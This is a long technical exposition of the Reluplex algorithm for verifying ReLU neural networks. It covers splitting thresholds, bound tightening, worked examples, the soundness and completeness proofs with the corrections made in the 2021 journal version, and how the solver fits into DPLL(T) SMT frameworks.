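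It is unclear whether the counts carry over, because Katz and colleagues don't say whether they reset them after a split. Albarghouthi's pseudocode calls itself on each of the two new problems and passes only the formula, which suggests that each branch starts counting from zero. If so, the second pair would need three repairs in the active branch instead of one, since the later two would each require a PivotForRelu step that also counts, but the answer would be the same.

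### Tightening bounds between repairs

The run above used only the bounds that the solver had at the start and those that the splits added. Reluplex can also derive tighter bounds from the tableau as it goes. For a basic variable xᵢ, the smallest value that its row allows is

Σ Tᵢⱼ·lⱼ (over all j with Tᵢⱼ > 0) + Σ Tᵢⱼ·uⱼ (over all j with Tᵢⱼ < 0)

If this value is higher than the current lower bound of xᵢ, it becomes the new lower bound. Exchanging lⱼ and uⱼ gives the largest possible value, which becomes the new upper bound if it is lower than the current one. Neither rule uses the current assignment, so the derived bounds hold for every solution in the branch.

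With these rules switched on, the query above needs no splits or repairs. After the first pivot, the row for f₁ is f₁ = −f₂ + y − a₃. Since y is at least 1.5, f₂ is at most 1 and a₃ is 0, f₁ must be at least 0.5. After the second pivot, the row for f₂ gives f₂ ≥ 0.5 in the same way. A neuron with a positive output must be active, so the solver can replace both ReLU constraints with their phase equations, and b₁ and b₂ must also be at least 0.5. Since b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, x must be both at least 0.5 and at most −0.5. (The solver may need a pivot to put x on the left-hand side before it can apply the rules.) The lower bound of x then exceeds its upper bound, and with no earlier split to undo, the solver returns UNSAT.

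A repair copies a single value between f and b, and simplex can undo this in the next step. Tightening instead transfers a range that every solution has to satisfy and that remains in force for the rest of the branch. Pivots can help with tightening, because each one gives the entering variable a row of its own, from which the solver may derive a bound that it could not read off before. In the example, simplex pivoted to bring f₁ back into range, and that pivot led to the bound on f₂. A failed repair can therefore still be useful if the pivots that follow it produce new rows. In the cycle they don't, because the same two versions of the third row keep alternating.

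Tightening takes time, and ordinary simplex implementations often use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile for Reluplex because eliminating a ReLU may avoid a split. They tightened the bounds of the entering variable after every pivot and the bounds of all rows once every few thousand pivots. In their experiments, after the solver split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening often eliminated all the others.

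A limit like this is necessary because tightening until nothing changes may never end. Suppose x = ½y and y = x, with both variables between 0 and 1. The first equation lowers the upper bound of x to ½, and the second then lowers the upper bound of y to ½. The first then lowers the upper bound of x to ¼, and so on. The upper bounds approach 0, the only solution, without reaching it.

Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut for neurons that are almost decided. If b is known to be at least −0.001, for example, the solver can raise this bound to 0 and treat the neuron as active. Any solution it finds is also a solution to the original query. But if it finds none, the original query might still have one with b between −0.001 and 0, so the shortcut alone can't prove a property.

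### Four neurons and one split

Tightening alone fails when the initial bounds leave too much room. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and four hidden neurons:

b₁ = x₁, b₂ = −x₁, b₃ = x₂, b₄ = −x₂
y = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄

The output is |x₁| + |x₂|, which is at most 2, so the query, whether it can lie between 2.5 and 3, is unsatisfiable. Each f is again between 0 and 1. The row for f₁ now gives only f₁ ≥ 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, which is weaker than the existing bound of 0. The same holds for the other three outputs, so no neuron has a fixed phase. The relaxation still has solutions, such as f₁ = f₂ = 1, f₃ = 0.5 and f₄ = 0 with both inputs at 0. Repair cannot succeed, and with a threshold of 5 the solver splits after at most 17 repairs, since each of the four pairs can be repaired four times before one is repaired a fifth time.

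Suppose the solver splits on the first pair. In the inactive branch, f₁ = 0, so the other three outputs must add up to at least 2.5. None of them can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.5. But f₃ ≥ 0.5 makes the third neuron active and requires x₂ ≥ 0.5, while f₄ ≥ 0.5 makes the fourth active and requires x₂ ≤ −0.5, so the branch is contradictory.

In the active branch, b₁ ≥ 0 means x₁ ≥ 0, so b₂ = −x₁ is at most 0. The second neuron is therefore inactive, and f₂ = 0. (Katz and colleagues state this test as an upper bound on b strictly below 0, but a bound of exactly 0 is enough, because the output is 0 either way.) Three outputs must again add up to at least 2.5, which gives the same contradiction for x₂.

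The solver refuted the query with one split, although four neurons have 16 phase patterns. Most of the saving comes from bound tightening. Without it, the solver would rely on simplex to close the branches and would need at least six splits, which produce seven branches. With the first neuron inactive, for example, simplex could still choose f₂ = f₃ = 1 and f₄ = 0.5, because nothing would link f₃ and f₄ through x₂ until the solver had also split on their ReLU pairs.

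### Choosing the threshold

The splitting threshold determines how long the solver keeps making repairs before it splits. If the solver splits on every undecided pair at the start, Reluplex does the same work as the old if-then-else encoding.

A low threshold causes unnecessary splits on queries that repair could solve. In the satisfiable query from the previous section, with x between 0 and 1 and y between 0.5 and 1, one repair was enough. Suppose the solver instead splits as soon as it sees the first broken pair, without tightening. If it tries the active branch first, simplex finds the solution directly and the split adds little work. If it tries the inactive branch first, it sets f₁ to 0 and simplex raises f₂ to 0.5 to compensate, which breaks the second pair. The solver then splits a second time and refutes both new branches before returning to the active branch of the first neuron.

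A high threshold wastes repairs when repair cannot succeed. On the unsatisfiable two-neuron query without tightening, a solver with threshold k makes 2k repairs if the counts carry over between branches, which is 10 repairs for k = 5 and 40 for k = 20. It makes two splits and refutes three branches in both cases. In a larger search, this waste recurs in one branch after another, because the solver cannot close an unsatisfiable branch with a satisfiable relaxation until it splits or tightens a bound. If the counts restart in each branch, the solver makes at least k repairs or PivotForRelu steps before every split.

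The best threshold therefore depends partly on the answer, which is unknown until the solver finishes. Katz and colleagues chose 5 because it worked well in their trials, but they published no comparison with other values. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) treats the threshold as a measure of how lazily the solver handles ReLUs, and notes that more eager splitting is better in some cases. It gives the threshold in the 2017 work as 20, but the original paper, which is the better authority on its own experiments, gives 5.

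The counts also determine which pair the solver splits on, which can matter more than when it splits. Swisa and Katz (2025) point out in *Learning to Split* that a poor choice of splits can produce exponentially many subproblems. Suppose the unsatisfiable two-neuron query had ten more neurons, each with its own input and no influence on the output. A solver that split on these ten first would have to refute the same contradiction in 2¹⁰ = 1024 branches. Reluplex would never split on them, because their pairs hold from the start and no step breaks them, so their counts stay at 0.

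This supports the intuition of Katz and colleagues that a threshold limits splitting to "problematic" pairs. But the repair count is only a rough guide to which pair to split on. A pair may need many repairs because another neuron keeps disturbing it, and then splitting on the other neuron might do more to resolve the query. In the two-neuron cycle, the solver split on the first pair only because it had repaired that pair first.

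### Why the search ends

With a threshold, Reluplex always terminates if simplex does. Bland's rule ensures that each simplex run terminates by preventing it from returning to an earlier set of basic variables. The tableau of the two-neuron query has nine variables, three of them basic, so there are at most 84 such sets before any split. If a simplex run does not refute the branch, the solver either returns SAT or makes one more repair.

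The solver cannot keep repairing forever, because each repair adds one to some pair's count. With m undecided pairs and a threshold of k, one of the counts must reach k after at most m(k − 1) + 1 repairs. For two pairs and a threshold of 5, this maximum is nine, so the cycle at the start of this section delayed the split for as long as possible.

After a split, the phase equation and the bound on b together imply the pair's ReLU constraint. The pair then holds whenever simplex has satisfied the equations and bounds, so the solver never has to repair it or split on it again in that branch. With n neurons, any path from the original query to a final branch therefore has at most n splits. After the nth split, only a linear problem remains, and simplex decides it.

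The argument works whether or not the counts restart after a split, but the limit on repairs differs. If the counts carry over, the solver repairs each pair at most k times along a path, so it makes at most nk repairs in total. For 300 neurons and a threshold of 5, that is 1,500. If the counts restart, the limit is the sum of m(k − 1) + 1 over m = 1, …, n, which is 180,900 for the same network.

Either number is small compared with the number of paths. The search tree can have up to 2ⁿ final branches, as many as a plain enumeration of phases, and up to 2ⁿ − 1 splits. Since the solver makes at most nk repairs between one split and the next, the whole search makes at most nk(2ⁿ − 1) repairs, each followed by a simplex run. The threshold therefore guarantees that the search ends, which it otherwise might not, but the search is still exponential in the worst case.

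## The soundness and completeness proof, and what the splitting rule must add

The argument that the search ends relied on the phase equation and the bound on b, which together force the ReLU pair to hold once the solver has chosen a phase. In an appendix to the 2017 paper, Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is correct, but the splitting rule in their proof sets only the bound. Without the phase equation, the solver's answers are still right, but on some queries it can never reach an answer.

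### Three separate claims

Reluplex's rules form a calculus, which specifies the steps a solver may take but not their order. A strategy determines which allowed step to take next. For example, the solver may correct bound violations before repairing ReLU pairs, and split on a pair after repairing it five times.

A calculus is sound if a query is satisfiable whenever the rules lead to SAT and unsatisfiable whenever they lead to UNSAT. It is complete if, for every query, some finite sequence of allowed steps ends in an answer. The strategy terminates if it reaches an answer on every query after finitely many steps.

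Soundness and termination are independent, since a solver that never answers is sound, and one that returns SAT on every query terminates but is not sound. Completeness does not imply termination, because it requires only that some sequence of steps reaches an answer. For example, if splitting adds phase equations, the rules can refute the |x| query from the previous section, but a solver that only makes repairs will never find the refutation. A strategy that always reaches an answer does imply completeness, because it produces the required sequence for every query.

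### Derivation trees

The proof describes a run as a derivation tree because the ReluSplit rule turns one configuration into two. Each node is a configuration, and its children are the result of applying one rule to it. Every rule except ReluSplit produces one child. A derivation starts from a tree containing only the initial configuration, and each step applies one rule to one leaf.

A derivation is a witness if its final tree has at least one SAT leaf, and a refutation if all the leaves of its final tree are UNSAT. The satisfiable query that the solver solved with a single repair gave a witness with one branch. The |x| query gave a refutation with three UNSAT leaves after two splits. A witness may leave other branches unfinished, since one solution is enough.

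The calculus is sound if every query with a witness is satisfiable and every query with a refutation is unsatisfiable. It is complete if every query has a witness or a refutation.

### Why a SAT answer is correct

The solver returns SAT when the current assignment α satisfies the current tableau T, bounds and list R of ReLU pairs. But the query consists of the initial tableau T₀, bounds l₀ and u₀, and list R₀. Two of the three lemmas in the appendix connect the current configuration to the initial one.

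Lemma 1 has two parts, which hold at every node other than SAT and UNSAT:

1. An assignment satisfies T if and only if it satisfies T₀.
2. The current assignment α satisfies T.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Both parts hold at the start, when T is T₀ and all values are 0. Pivots preserve the solutions of the equations, and updates keep the assignment consistent with them. The remaining rules leave the tableau and the assignment alone. (The printed proof covers Update_b and Update_f but skips the ordinary simplex update, for which the same argument works.)

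Lemma 3 also has two parts: R always equals R₀, and bounds only tighten. The first holds because no rule adds or removes a ReLU pair. For the second, Katz and colleagues say that only the two tightening rules change bounds, which overlooks ReluSplit. The lemma is still true, because ReluSplit applies only when b has a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound, and replacing either with 0 narrows the range.

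Soundness for SAT follows directly. When ReluSuccess applies, α satisfies T and therefore T₀. It lies within the current bounds, and so within the wider initial ones. It satisfies every pair in R, which is the same list as R₀. So α is a solution to the original query, no matter how often the solver violated a pair earlier.

### Why an UNSAT answer is correct

For UNSAT, the proof uses Lemma 2 to show that the solver cannot close every branch of a query that has a solution. The lemma states that if an assignment α\* satisfies the initial equations and bounds, then every derivation tree contains either a SAT leaf or an unfinished leaf whose bounds α\* still satisfies.

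The assignment α\* stays fixed throughout the argument, while the solver's own assignment α changes. The proof again checks rule by rule that no step can remove α\* from the tree.

Pivots, updates and repairs do not change any bounds, so α\* remains within them. After a split, α\* satisfies the bounds of at least one of the two branches, because its value for b is at least 0 or at most 0. In the two-neuron network with x between −1 and 1 and y between 0.5 and 1, if the solver splits on the first pair, the solution with x = 0.5 is in the active branch and the one with x = −0.5 is in the inactive branch.

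Tightening is safe because it removes only values that no solution can have. If α\* satisfies a row and the bounds of all the non-basic variables, its value for the basic variable cannot be lower than the minimum the row allows.

That leaves the rule that returns UNSAT, which applies when a basic variable xᵢ is out of bounds and its row has no slack. Suppose xᵢ is below its lower bound under α, while α\* is within all bounds. By Lemma 1, both assignments satisfy the row of xᵢ, so subtracting one from the other gives

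α\*(xᵢ) − α(xᵢ) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ·(α\*(xⱼ) − α(xⱼ))

The left-hand side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. If its coefficient Tᵢⱼ is positive, then α\* gives xⱼ a higher value than α does. That value is within bounds, so the solver has room to raise xⱼ. If Tᵢⱼ is negative, the solver has room to lower xⱼ. Either way the row has slack, so the rule could not have applied. The case where xᵢ is above its upper bound is symmetric.

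A solution to the query satisfies the initial equations and bounds, so it can serve as α\*. Lemma 2 then implies that every tree for a satisfiable query has a leaf other than UNSAT, so the query has no refutation.

This argument does not require α to satisfy the ReLU constraints. The UNSAT rule uses the current values only to show that a row has no slack, which requires α to satisfy the tableau but not the ReLU pairs. The argument holds even after a repair has pushed a non-basic variable out of bounds. Suppose xⱼ is above its upper bound and would have to rise to bring xᵢ back within its own bounds. Every permitted value of xⱼ is lower than the current one and would move xᵢ further out of bounds. Violated pairs can therefore delay an answer but cannot make it wrong, since SAT requires every pair to hold and UNSAT follows from the equations and bounds alone.

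### The completeness proof

To prove completeness, Katz and colleagues need to find only one strategy that always reaches an answer, however slow. Theirs has two steps:

1. Apply ReluSplit until it no longer applies anywhere.
2. Run simplex on every leaf, following a rule such as Bland's.

The first step enumerates every case, which Reluplex is meant to avoid, but the size of the tree does not matter for a proof that an answer exists.

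The second step depends on Katz and colleagues' claim that the bounds in each leaf force every ReLU to be active or inactive, so that any simplex solution also satisfies the ReLU constraints. Simplex would then either return UNSAT or find an assignment to which ReluSuccess applies.

The claim is false for the rule as printed, which creates two branches and changes one bound in each:

- in the active branch, the lower bound of b becomes 0
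- in the inactive branch, the upper bound of b becomes 0

These bounds fix the sign of b but do not relate f to b. For example, f can be 1 while b is 0 in the active branch or −1 in the inactive branch. Both pairs violate the ReLU constraint, but simplex can accept either one because it satisfies the bounds.

The satisfiable query with x between 0 and 1 and y between 0.5 and 1 shows the problem. In the leaf with b₁ ≥ 0 and b₂ ≤ 0, simplex can stop at the same assignment it reached before the repair in the original run, with f₁ = 0.5 and b₁ = 0, so ReluSuccess does not apply. One repair would let the search continue here, but the proof's strategy makes no repairs.

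### A query that the printed rules cannot refute

Further repairs do not help on an unsatisfiable query. Lemma 2 assumes only that α\* satisfies the equations and bounds, so α\* can be any solution to the linear relaxation, including one that violates every ReLU constraint. If the relaxation has a solution, the lemma therefore rules out every refutation, even when the query is unsatisfiable.

The |x| query, with x between −1 and 1 and y between 1.5 and 2, is such a case. Let α\* be the solution to its relaxation that simplex found before the first repair:

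f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0.5, y = 1.5

with every other variable at 0. Splitting on both pairs gives four branches, and α\* is within the bounds of all of them, because b₁ = b₂ = 0 satisfies both b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0. With phase equations, all four would be contradictory:

| Branch | Inputs that the bounds on b allow | Output according to the phase equations |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ ≥ 0, b₂ ≥ 0 | x = 0 | y = x − x = 0 |
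| b₁ ≥ 0, b₂ ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | y = x, at most 1 |
| b₁ ≤ 0, b₂ ≥ 0 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | y = −x, at most 1 |
| b₁ ≤ 0, b₂ ≤ 0 | x = 0 | y = 0 |

The example does not depend on the zeros. With x = b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5, the same values of f₁, f₂ and y fit the second branch.

Lemma 2 covers every rule in the calculus, so no combination of splits, repairs, pivots and tightening can refute this query. The calculus cannot derive SAT either, because the query has no solution and SAT answers are sound. The calculus as printed is therefore incomplete. If a query's relaxation has no solution, simplex finds the contradiction without splitting, and if the relaxation has one, there is no refutation. The calculus can thus refute exactly the queries that simplex refutes by itself, and splitting would contribute nothing to a proof of UNSAT.

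Termination fails for the same reason. On the |x| query, the solver would reach the splitting threshold and split on both pairs. ReluSplit could not then apply again, because it requires bounds on both sides of 0, and b₁ and b₂ would no longer have them. The pairs would stay broken, and the solver would keep repairing them forever.

Lemma 2 does not establish whether a witness always exists for satisfiable queries. Neither does the printed proof, because it relies on the false claim about the leaves in both cases.

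### Whether the omission is only a misprint

The equation is missing from the accompanying text as well as the figure that lists the rules, since both describe the two guesses as changes to the bounds of b. In the proof of Lemma 1, Katz and colleagues state that ReluSplit leaves the tableau unchanged, which rules out a new equation. In the proof of Lemma 2, they state that all other bounds stay the same in both branches, which rules out setting f to 0 in the inactive branch.

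Their remarks on eliminating ReLUs suggest that they intended more than the 2017 calculus states. They write that when tightening shows that a neuron has only one possible phase, the solver can fix the ReLU to that phase without splitting. If fixing means replacing the ReLU constraint with its phase equation, the solver can refute the |x| query, as it did in the previous section when tightening was switched on. But the calculus has no rule for this replacement. The printed test for an active neuron also requires a lower bound strictly above 0, so a split, which sets the bound to exactly 0, does not meet it. Elsewhere in the appendix, however, in the shortcut for almost decided neurons, they treat a lower bound of 0 on b as sufficient.

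Their experiments are stronger evidence. The solver proved several aircraft-controller properties only after tens of thousands of splits. Under the printed rules, it could have answered UNSAT only if the relaxation had no solutions, and simplex would have detected this before the first split. The program must therefore have used something missing from the printed rules, presumably the phase equations.

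Other descriptions of Reluplex do include the equations. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, published later in 2017, one subproblem has b ≤ 0 and f = 0 and the other has b ≥ 0 and f = b. Albarghouthi also puts a phase equation in each case. He justifies the split with a logical equivalence: if F is the whole problem and F₁ and F₂ describe the two phases, then

F ≡ (F ∧ F₁) ∨ (F ∧ F₂)

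The same equivalence would hold if F₁ and F₂ contained only the bounds on b. Since F includes the constraint f = max(0, b), adding b ≥ 0 already implies f = b. The phase equation is therefore logically redundant, but simplex still needs it because simplex uses only the tableau and the bounds, not the list of ReLU pairs.

### The corrected rule

The splitting rule in the paper's 2021 journal version closes the gap. In the inactive branch, the rule makes the upper bound of b at most 0 and sets both bounds of f to 0. In the active branch, it makes the lower bound of b at least 0 and adds the equation f = b to the tableau. Only the active branch needs a new equation, because it has to keep two variables equal, while bounds alone can fix f at 0 in the inactive branch.

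The new equation is c = f − b, where c is a fresh auxiliary variable like a₄ in the previous section. c starts at the current difference between f and b, so the assignment still satisfies the tableau. If the pair is broken, c may be out of bounds, but simplex can correct it like any other variable. If b or f is basic when the equation is added, the expression from its row replaces it, so that only non-basic variables appear on the right-hand side.

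An added equation removes solutions, so the first part of Lemma 1 can no longer hold in both directions. The 2021 lemma keeps only the direction that soundness for SAT requires, which is that an assignment that satisfies the current tableau also satisfies the initial one.

The proof of soundness for UNSAT used the other direction to show that α\* satisfies the row without slack. The revised Lemma 2 includes this in its conclusion, which states that α\* satisfies both the tableau and the bounds of the surviving leaf. The lemma also makes a stronger assumption, that α\* satisfies every ReLU constraint. Without it the lemma would be false, since the assignment with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5 does not survive in any of the four branches once they have phase equations.

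With the stronger assumption, the proof for ReluSplit is short. If α\* gives b a value of at least 0, then max(0, b) is b, so α\* satisfies f = b and remains a solution in the active branch. If the value is at most 0, α\* satisfies f = 0 and remains a solution in the inactive branch. The stronger assumption does not weaken soundness, because any solution to the query satisfies the ReLU constraints by definition. It only removes an unwanted consequence of the old lemma, which also applied to assignments that were never solutions.

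| | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive branch | b ≤ 0 | b ≤ 0 and f = 0 |
| Active branch | b ≥ 0 | b ≥ 0 and f = b |
| Lemma 1, first part | T and T₀ have the same solutions | Every solution of T is a solution of T₀ |
| Lemma 2, assumption about α\* | Satisfies the initial equations and bounds | Also satisfies every ReLU constraint |
| Lemma 2, surviving leaf | α\* is within its bounds | α\* also satisfies its tableau |
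| Lemma 3 | ReLU pairs stay the same and bounds only tighten | The same |

The completeness proof keeps its two steps, but the first now applies ReluSplit once to each ReLU, instead of until the rule no longer applies. This matters for neurons whose sign is already known. Suppose x is between 0 and 1 in the |x| query. Tightening can then establish that b₁ is between 0 and 1 and b₂ is between −1 and 0. Under the 2017 condition, the solver could not then split on either pair, so it would get no phase equations even if the rule supplied them. Splitting on every ReLU avoids this. The journal version also specifies that, when tightening decides a phase, linear constraints like those from a split should replace the ReLU constraint.

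After the first step, every leaf is a linear problem in which the bounds and equations imply all the ReLU constraints. Simplex either shows that the leaf has no solution or finds an assignment to which ReluSuccess applies, so the claim that failed in 2017 now holds. The argument for termination with a splitting threshold also works again.

### Other corrections in the journal version

A further rule returns UNSAT when a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. In 2017, Katz and colleagues described this test in the text but did not include it among the rules. The simplex update cannot handle such a variable because it has to choose a value between the bounds and none exists. The rule is sound because α\* could not be within contradictory bounds either. The journal version also corrects the claim that the example network's output equals its input, restricting it to non-negative inputs.

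Another correction concerns the proof that the verification problem is NP-complete. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula, in which each clause lists three alternatives, into a network with one input for each logical variable. An input near 0 stands for false and one near 1 for true. Linear constraints cannot exclude the values in between, so Katz and colleagues added ReLUs that compute

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

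for a very small ε, and required the result to be between 0 and ε. This was meant to keep x within ε of 0 or 1. But at x = ½ the result is 0, which the requirement allows. If every input is ½, each of the three alternatives in a clause also has the value ½, whether or not it is negated. Their sum is 1½, and a sum of 1 is enough for the network to count the clause as true. The 2017 construction would therefore classify every 3-SAT formula as satisfiable. The journal version requires the result to be at least ε/2, which rules out x = ½ and forces each input close to 0 or 1.

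## Dividing the work between a SAT engine and the Reluplex theory solver

The Reluplex calculus decides whether all the constraints in a list can hold together. Many questions about networks also contain an "or", and the calculus has no rule for that. Suppose a network gives a score to each of three options and the option with the lowest score wins, much as in the aircraft controllers that Katz and colleagues tested. To prove that option 1 always wins, one searches for an input on which it doesn't. This can happen in two ways:

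y₂ ≤ y₁ or y₃ ≤ y₁

(A tie counts as a failure here. If ties were acceptable, both inequalities would be strict.)

For a small example, take the two hidden neurons from the previous sections, with b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and x between −1 and 1, and give the network three outputs:

y₁ = 2f₁ + f₂
y₂ = 2f₁ + 2f₂ + 1
y₃ = f₁ + 1.5

Substituting these turns y₂ ≤ y₁ into f₂ ≤ −1 and y₃ ≤ y₁ into f₁ + f₂ ≥ 1.5. Neither is possible, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number and f₁ + f₂ = |x| is at most 1. The solver should therefore return UNSAT. Below, t stands for f₁ + f₂. As before, the solver starts with f₁ and f₂ between 0 and 1 and derives no tighter bounds.

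A SAT engine handles the logical "or", and simplex handles the inequalities. Either side could handle the ReLUs, and the amount of computation a query needs depends on which one does.

### What DPLL(T) requires of a theory solver

In DPLL(T), the SAT engine and the theory solver communicate through a few operations. Dutertre and de Moura list four:

- Assert adds a fact, such as x ≤ −4, to those already in force.
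- Check determines whether all the facts in force are consistent. If they aren't, it returns an explanation, which is a subset of them that is already contradictory.
- Backtrack returns to an earlier consistent state.
- Propagate, which is optional, reports other facts that follow from those in force.

Assert is allowed to miss a contradiction, but Check must detect it. The SAT engine can therefore assert several facts quickly and then run one slower check.

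Earlier simplex-based solvers added a row to the tableau for each asserted inequality and removed it on backtracking, which sometimes took a pivot. Dutertre and de Moura instead put every linear expression in the formula into the tableau at the start, so asserting a fact only changes a bound. Their own example has two rows:

s₁ = −x + y
s₂ = x + y

All values start at 0. When the SAT engine asserts x ≤ −4, the solver lowers x to −4, which raises s₁ to 4. Asserting x ≥ −8 changes no values. Asserting s₁ ≤ 1 makes s₁ too large, so the solver pivots s₁ with y and lowers s₁ to 1:

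y = x + s₁
s₂ = 2x + s₁

Now x = −4, y = −3 and s₂ = −7. If the SAT engine next asserts s₂ ≥ −3, the check fails because x and s₁ are both at their upper bounds, so s₂ cannot increase. The explanation is x ≤ −4, s₁ ≤ 1 and s₂ ≥ −3. It omits x ≥ −8, which played no part in the contradiction, and it is minimal because removing any of the three bounds would remove the contradiction.

To backtrack, the solver restores the old bound of s₂ from a stack. It keeps the current tableau and returns to the assignment from the last successful check, which still satisfies the bounds because backtracking only loosens them.

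Propagation could have avoided the failed check. With x ≤ −4 and s₁ ≤ 1, the row for s₂ implies s₂ ≤ −7, so the solver can report that s₂ ≥ −3 is false before the SAT engine tries it. Dutertre and de Moura tested three levels of propagation in their earlier solver, Simplics. A low-overhead version without pivots did better than no propagation or a complete version with pivots. Bound tightening in Reluplex uses the same calculation of a variable's bound from its row.

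Dutertre and de Moura call minimal explanations critical. They saw dramatic improvements in Simplics and Yices, which produce minimal explanations, over the older ICS, which doesn't. However, comparing whole programs can't isolate the effect of one feature. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (2013), nearly every leading SMT solver used their design as the core of its linear arithmetic.

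### Every phase in the SAT engine from the start

With the if-then-else encoding, each ReLU contributes two clauses, so the SAT engine starts with five:

f₂ ≤ −1 or t ≥ 1.5
b₁ < 0 or f₁ = b₁
b₁ ≥ 0 or f₁ = 0
b₂ < 0 or f₂ = b₂
b₂ ≥ 0 or f₂ = 0

(Simplex accepts only ≤ and ≥, so Dutertre and de Moura rewrite b₁ < 0 as b₁ ≤ −δ, where δ is a symbol for a very small positive number. The solver calculates with expressions such as 2 − 3δ and replaces δ by an actual number once it has found a solution.)

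Some SMT solvers check the arithmetic only after the SAT engine has satisfied every clause. With such a solver, the SAT engine might choose f₂ ≤ −1 and then make both neurons active. Simplex rejects this combination because f₂ cannot be negative, whatever the phases are. If the explanation is minimal, the SAT engine learns that f₂ ≤ −1 is false and has wasted only the two phase choices. If the explanation listed every choice, the SAT engine would also have to try the other three combinations of phases.

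The SAT engine must now choose t ≥ 1.5, and three more rejections complete the proof. Each row below shows a set of choices that simplex rejects. The rows omit the network equations and initial bounds, which always hold.

| Rejected choices | Reason |
|---|---|
| f₂ ≤ −1 | f₂ is at least 0 |
| t ≥ 1.5, f₁ = b₁ and f₂ = b₂ | b₁ + b₂ = x − x = 0 |
| t ≥ 1.5 and f₂ = 0 | f₁ is at most 1 |
| t ≥ 1.5 and f₁ = 0 | f₂ is at most 1 |

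Solvers can reduce the waste by checking the arithmetic after each choice. Simplex would then reject f₂ ≤ −1 before the SAT engine had chosen any phases. But this doesn't help with satisfiable queries. If the 1.5 in the third output were 0.5, the second condition would become t ≥ 0.5 and the query would be satisfiable. Option 1 would fail to win at x = 0.5, for example, where y₁ and y₃ are both 1. The SAT engine still couldn't return SAT until it had satisfied all five clauses, which requires a phase for each neuron. A network with 300 ReLUs requires 300 phases, and a wrong one can make a satisfiable query look contradictory until the SAT engine revises it.

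### Phases on demand

If ReLU(b, f) is a relation that the theory solver understands, the SAT engine starts with only one choice to make:

f₂ ≤ −1 or t ≥ 1.5
ReLU(b₁, f₁)
ReLU(b₂, f₂)

In the satisfiable version, the SAT engine discards f₂ ≤ −1 and asserts t ≥ 0.5. Reluplex then finds x = 0.5 with a single repair, as in the original example, and neither the SAT engine nor Reluplex chooses a phase.

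The unsatisfiable version leads to the repair cycle described earlier, so the solver eventually has to split. In *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories* (2006), Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues argue that a theory solver should delegate such splits to the SAT engine rather than keep its own search tree. In one of their examples, a program writes a value at position i of an array and then reads position j, so the result depends on whether i = j. A solver for arrays may need to consider many such cases, and a SAT engine is already built to search through them.

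In their scheme, the theory solver applies its rules until it reaches one that would create several branches. It then stops and returns the alternatives as one or more clauses. The SAT engine adds these to its own, makes its choices, and the theory solver resumes. For a ReLU pair, the alternatives are

(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0)

A SAT engine works with clauses, which contain only "or", so this becomes four of them:

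b ≥ 0 or b ≤ 0
b ≥ 0 or f = 0
f = b or b ≤ 0
f = b or f = 0

The middle two clauses are almost the same as the if-then-else clauses. Splitting on demand thus gives the SAT engine the same information as the older encoding, but for one neuron at a time instead of all at once. The splitting rule printed in 2017 omits the phase equations, so it would produce only the first clause, which every number satisfies.

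The scheme also matches the interface that King describes for the SMT solver CVC4. A theory solver may leave a check undecided during the search, but once the SAT engine's choices satisfy every clause, it must accept them, reject them with an explanation, or return a clause that they don't yet satisfy. Reluplex can return the splitting clauses at this point, after its repairs have failed.

The theory solver could in principle keep returning new clauses forever, because they may contain statements that were not in the original formula, such as f₁ = b₁. Barrett and colleagues therefore require all the statements it might introduce to come from a finite set. They also require the theory solver to reach an answer by itself once the SAT engine has decided all of these statements. Reluplex needs only four for each neuron: b ≥ 0, b ≤ 0, f = b and f = 0. Once they are decided, only a linear problem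 remains, which Reluplex can solve by itself.

The phase equation f = b is a practical problem because Dutertre and de Moura's fast backtracking depends on a fixed tableau. One solution is to include a row c = f − b for every pair from the start and leave c without bounds. A split then sets both bounds of c to 0, and backtracking removes them. This adds one row for each neuron, including neurons on which the solver never splits.

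On the unsatisfiable query, the solver starts by splitting on the first pair. Simplex rejects f₁ = 0, and the splitting clauses then leave only f₁ = b₁ and b₁ ≥ 0, so the SAT engine has no choice left for this neuron. After more repairs, the solver splits on the second pair. Simplex rejects f₂ = 0, and the remaining case, f₂ = b₂, contradicts f₁ = b₁. Counting the rejection of f₂ ≤ −1, these are the same four rejections as in the table.

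Splitting on demand therefore saves no work in this example, where both neurons matter, and the failed repairs add work. It saves work in larger networks where many neurons never need a phase. The savings also depend on whether the SAT engine keeps old splitting clauses. If it does, it has to satisfy them in every later branch, even where repair might have fixed the pair. The framework of Barrett and colleagues allows the SAT engine to discard such clauses, with restrictions that ensure the search still ends.

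Barrett and colleagues prove that their scheme is correct and argue that it makes theory solvers much simpler. They also believe it will make them faster, because splits inside a theory solver can interfere with the SAT engine's own decision strategy, but they report no measurements. They leave for later work the question of how a theory solver should advise the SAT engine on which splits to try first.

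### Late splitting in other arithmetic solvers

Before Reluplex, solvers for linear arithmetic already postponed other kinds of splits, such as those for disequalities like x ≠ 3. Simplex can't represent x ≠ 3 as a bound, because the permitted values lie on both sides of 3, so the solver may eventually have to choose between x < 3 and x > 3.

Dutertre and de Moura replace every disequality with this choice at the start, though they acknowledge that this may seem wasteful. Their previous method tested whether the other constraints forced an expression to be zero, and these tests took up to 30% of the running time on a few problems. After the change, Simplics solved six benchmark problems that it could not solve before.

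King's solver puts disequalities on a list and runs simplex without them. When simplex has found an assignment that satisfies everything else, the solver checks each disequality on the list. Suppose one of them is x ≠ 3. If x is 5, the disequality holds and no split is necessary. If x is 3, the solver returns a clause that makes the SAT engine choose between x < 3 and x > 3.

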